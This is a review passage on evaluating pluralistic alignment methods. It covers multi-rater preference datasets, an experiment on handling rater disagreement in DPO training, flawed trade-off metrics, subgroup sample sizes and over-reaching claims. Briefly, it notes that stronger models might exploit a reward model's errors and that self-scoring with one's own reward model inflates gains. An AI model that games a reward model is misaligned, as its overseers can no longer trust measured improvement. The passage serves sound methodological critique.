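People can exaggerate their preferences when grading. Wojtowicz and colleagues design a voting procedure that counts only which option each person prefers on each question, so nobody gains by exaggerating. A developer may therefore have to choose between learning how strongly people feel and removing the incentive to overstate it.

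### Datasets with many raters

Most of the figures below come from Wu and Bodhwani's inventory.

| Dataset | People | Data |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 from 75 countries | Feedback on live conversations with 21 language models, linked to a profile of each person |
| Community Alignment | Samples from five countries | Nearly 200,000 comparisons in several languages |
| Rushes | 8,167 users | 44,226 choices in stories, recorded in order |
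| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 from the United States and Germany | 27,375 ratings on five qualities |

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers many countries but averages only 20 people from each. If 20 randomly chosen people from a country answered the same question, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. PRISM is therefore better suited to studying individuals than to estimating what people in a typical country want.

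Community Alignment averages about 40,000 comparisons per country but covers only five countries. The same project compared 21 language models with 15,000 people, and Ali and colleagues report that the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's. This matters for any dataset whose candidate responses come from language models, because even diverse raters can only choose among the answers the models produce.

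Rushes has about five choices per user, in order. Repeated choices like these can help distinguish disagreement between people from changes in one person's preferences. Some other datasets replace people with synthetic personas. Such personas can test whether a model responds to a description of a person, but even thousands of them can't show how common a view is.

### An experiment on how to use ratings

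Ali and colleagues tested how decisions made after collecting ratings affect the trained model. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' toxicity from 0 to 1.

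| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it discards the information about who disagreed, so this test gives little reason to keep every rating instead of averaging them.

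Majority voting may have done little better than a single rater because each response had only three raters. Three people choosing among five options often all choose differently, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. With 20 raters per response, majority voting might trail by less. The unanimity rule may have done poorly for lack of data, since it kept only about 15% of the responses, or roughly 260.

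The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a binary scale (0.242 against 0.198), and a three-point scale fell in between at 0.225. Participants used only the five-point scale, though. Ali and colleagues converted these ratings to the coarser scales afterwards and dropped the neutral ones from the binary version. The comparison therefore shows how much is lost by discarding detail, but not how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

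When Ali and colleagues pooled the toxicity and emotional awareness data, training reduced toxicity by only 0.159, compared with 0.243 when they trained on the toxicity data alone. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount whether they trained on the emotional awareness data alone or on the pooled data.

The experiment also found that models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Members of the same group often disagreed too. Agreement within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

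The design can show how the treatment of ratings changes a model's toxicity, but not whether the model represents its raters. The study judged every version by how far toxicity fell, and a model could become less toxic while ignoring a group entirely. All seven models also lacked safety training, so a model that already avoids toxic language might benefit much less.

### Measures of success on several criteria

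Hypervolume, the most common measure of a set of trade-offs, depends on the choice of reference point. Suppose method X always scores (6, 6), and method Y can score either (10, 1) or (1, 10). Measured from (0, 0), X has a hypervolume of 36 and Y has 19, but from (−10, −10), X has 256 and Y has 319. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so they provide no natural reference point, and the developer's choice can decide which method wins. Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether each user gets the trade-off they requested.

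The mean inner product does take the requested weights into account, because it uses them to compute the weighted totals it averages. In the earlier example of two adjustable models with the same hypervolume, it is 8.3 for the model that gives each user the right trade-off and 7.0 for the one that swaps two users' trade-offs.

Like any weighted sum, this measure depends on the scale of each criterion's scores. It can also be high when users have no control. For example, a model that ignores the request and always scores (8.4, 8.4) has a mean of 8.4, slightly higher than the 8.3 of the model that follows the request.

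The worst-case win rate is the share of prompts on which a method's lowest score beats the reference model's lowest score, so it ignores the size of each win or loss. Suppose the reference model always scores (5, 4) on two criteria. A method that scores (6, 5) on 60% of prompts and (9, 0) on the rest has a win rate of 60%, but its average lowest score is 3, compared with 4 for the reference model. The "worst case" is also taken over criteria, not people, so a high win rate doesn't show that the worst-served people are better off.

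### Scoring a method with its own reward model

When the same reward model both guides a method and scores the results, the model's errors count as improvements. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, but the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 selects the response with the highest score, so the measured gain would average 1.77 points even though the true gain is zero.

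A second reward model whose errors are independent would correctly show no gain. But reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would still show a gain of about 0.88. This is one reason to be cautious about RMOD. Its lead was clear when its reward models scored the responses, but within sampling error when GPT-4o judged them.

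A language model can be a more independent judge, but its judgements also need checking. Ali and colleagues had two experts assess 50 responses, and the experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. With so few responses, the margin of error is about ten points. An average agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge agrees with some groups more than others. Wu and Bodhwani warn that when people disagree about what is reasonable, using one language model as the final judge again imposes a single standard on everyone. They suggest keeping several human judgements and reporting how those judgements vary.

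### When errors in different groups cancel out

Measures for groups compare a model's answers with those of real people. For multiple-choice questions, a common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the people's probabilities for each answer. It is 0 when the probabilities match exactly and 1 when the model and the people have no answer in common.

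For Wu and Bodhwani's model that swaps the preferences of two equal-sized groups, this distance is 0.6 for each group but 0 for the whole population, because the two groups' errors cancel.

An exact reversal is unlikely in practice, but a model that ignores groups has a similar effect. Suppose that 90% of the population belongs to a group that chooses A 80% of the time, and the other 10% to a group that chooses it 20% of the time. Overall, the population chooses A 74% of the time. A model that chooses A 74% of the time for everyone matches the population exactly, but it is off by 0.06 for the majority and 0.54 for the minority. The average distance is 0.11 if groups are weighted by size and 0.30 if they are weighted equally, while the distance for the worst-served group is 0.54. A developer should choose among these figures according to the claim being made, and publish the result for each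 group.

The distance can also be small when a model leaves out a view entirely. If people in a group choose three answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gives them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose.

A model that is supposed to cover the reasonable views on an issue needs a different test. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's views that people hold. A model that lists six views, including three of the four that people hold, has a coverage of 75% and a validity of 50%. If coverage were the only measure, a model could improve its score by listing more views.

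If a model is supposed to adopt a group's perspective, tests should show that its answers move closer to the group's, not just that they change. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and the model supports it 50% of the time by default but 90% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The instruction makes the model exaggerate the group's view, widening the gap between them from 10 to 30 percentage points. Tests should also include questions on which groups agree, because a model that invents differences there is relying on stereotypes.

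### How many raters a subgroup needs

A group's true preferences are also uncertain, because developers estimate them from a sample. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share choosing an answer. The margin is widest at p = 0.5. A margin of five percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, so at least 385 people. A margin of ten points requires only 97.

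The 385 people must all belong to the group and answer the same question. If the group is 10% of the population, a random sample of the whole population would need about 3,850 people to include that many. Combining two genders, four age bands and five countries makes 40 subgroups, which together need 15,400 people. Comparing two groups also takes more people, because both estimates are uncertain. With 385 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about seven points, and reducing it to five takes 769 in each.

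By this standard, Ali and colleagues' data support only broad comparisons. Their sample includes 138 Black participants, which would give a margin of error of about eight points if they had all rated the same response. But only about three people rated each response, so the data can't show how any group felt about a particular one. The group differences they report come from combining ratings of many responses.

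### Where claims go beyond the evidence

Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works available by October 14, 2026. Only 29 both state a pluralistic aim and specify a population, country or subgroup whose judgements determine success. They stress that they excluded the other 41 under their coding rules and were not judging quality. Some of the 41 study individuals, for instance, or pursue a different aim such as protecting the worst-served group. But 16 of the 41 describe an aim or perspective without specifying the people it should match, so their results can't show that a system represents a population. A single researcher coded the works, so another might have classified some of them differently.

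None of the 29 works tests whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani also find limited evidence that pluralistic methods improve outcomes for the people who use them.

Most methods for balancing criteria fall outside the survey. Their main limitation is the narrow range of models and criteria in the tests:

| Method | Largest language model in its tests with several criteria or groups | Criteria or groups |
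|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 2 billion parameters | Two to ten criteria |
| Swiss-Knife | 3 billion, with scorers based on a 7-billion model | Three criteria |
| PARM | 65 billion | Two criteria, or three with a 7-billion model |
| UniARM | 13 billion | Two or three criteria |
| MOC | 8 billion | Two or three criteria |
| Worst-case DPO, by Ramesh and colleagues | 2 billion | Five countries |

Five of the six tests used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. The sixth, PARM's, used a 65-billion-parameter model from 2023, Alpaca-65B. Only RMOD's test covered more than three criteria. All these models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the results may not carry over. A stronger model might be better at finding responses that exploit a reward model's errors. It might also follow a written description of the desired trade-off so well that steering adds little, so a test on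 a current model should include plain written instructions among the methods compared.

Tests with real people are also limited. Ramesh and colleagues used survey answers from different countries, but no one from those countries judged the model's responses. Ali and colleagues trained on real people's ratings but used a language model to judge the results. Shenfeld and colleagues did ask people to judge GPT-4o's personalised responses, but there were only 28 volunteers, and they were not a sample of any particular group.

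In a more convincing test, members of the groups concerned who had no part in training the system would compare its responses with those of a simpler method. Four groups of 385 would require 1,540 people. Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants a total of about $6,000 for a task of roughly 15 minutes. At the same rate, paying participants in the larger test would cost about $8,400.
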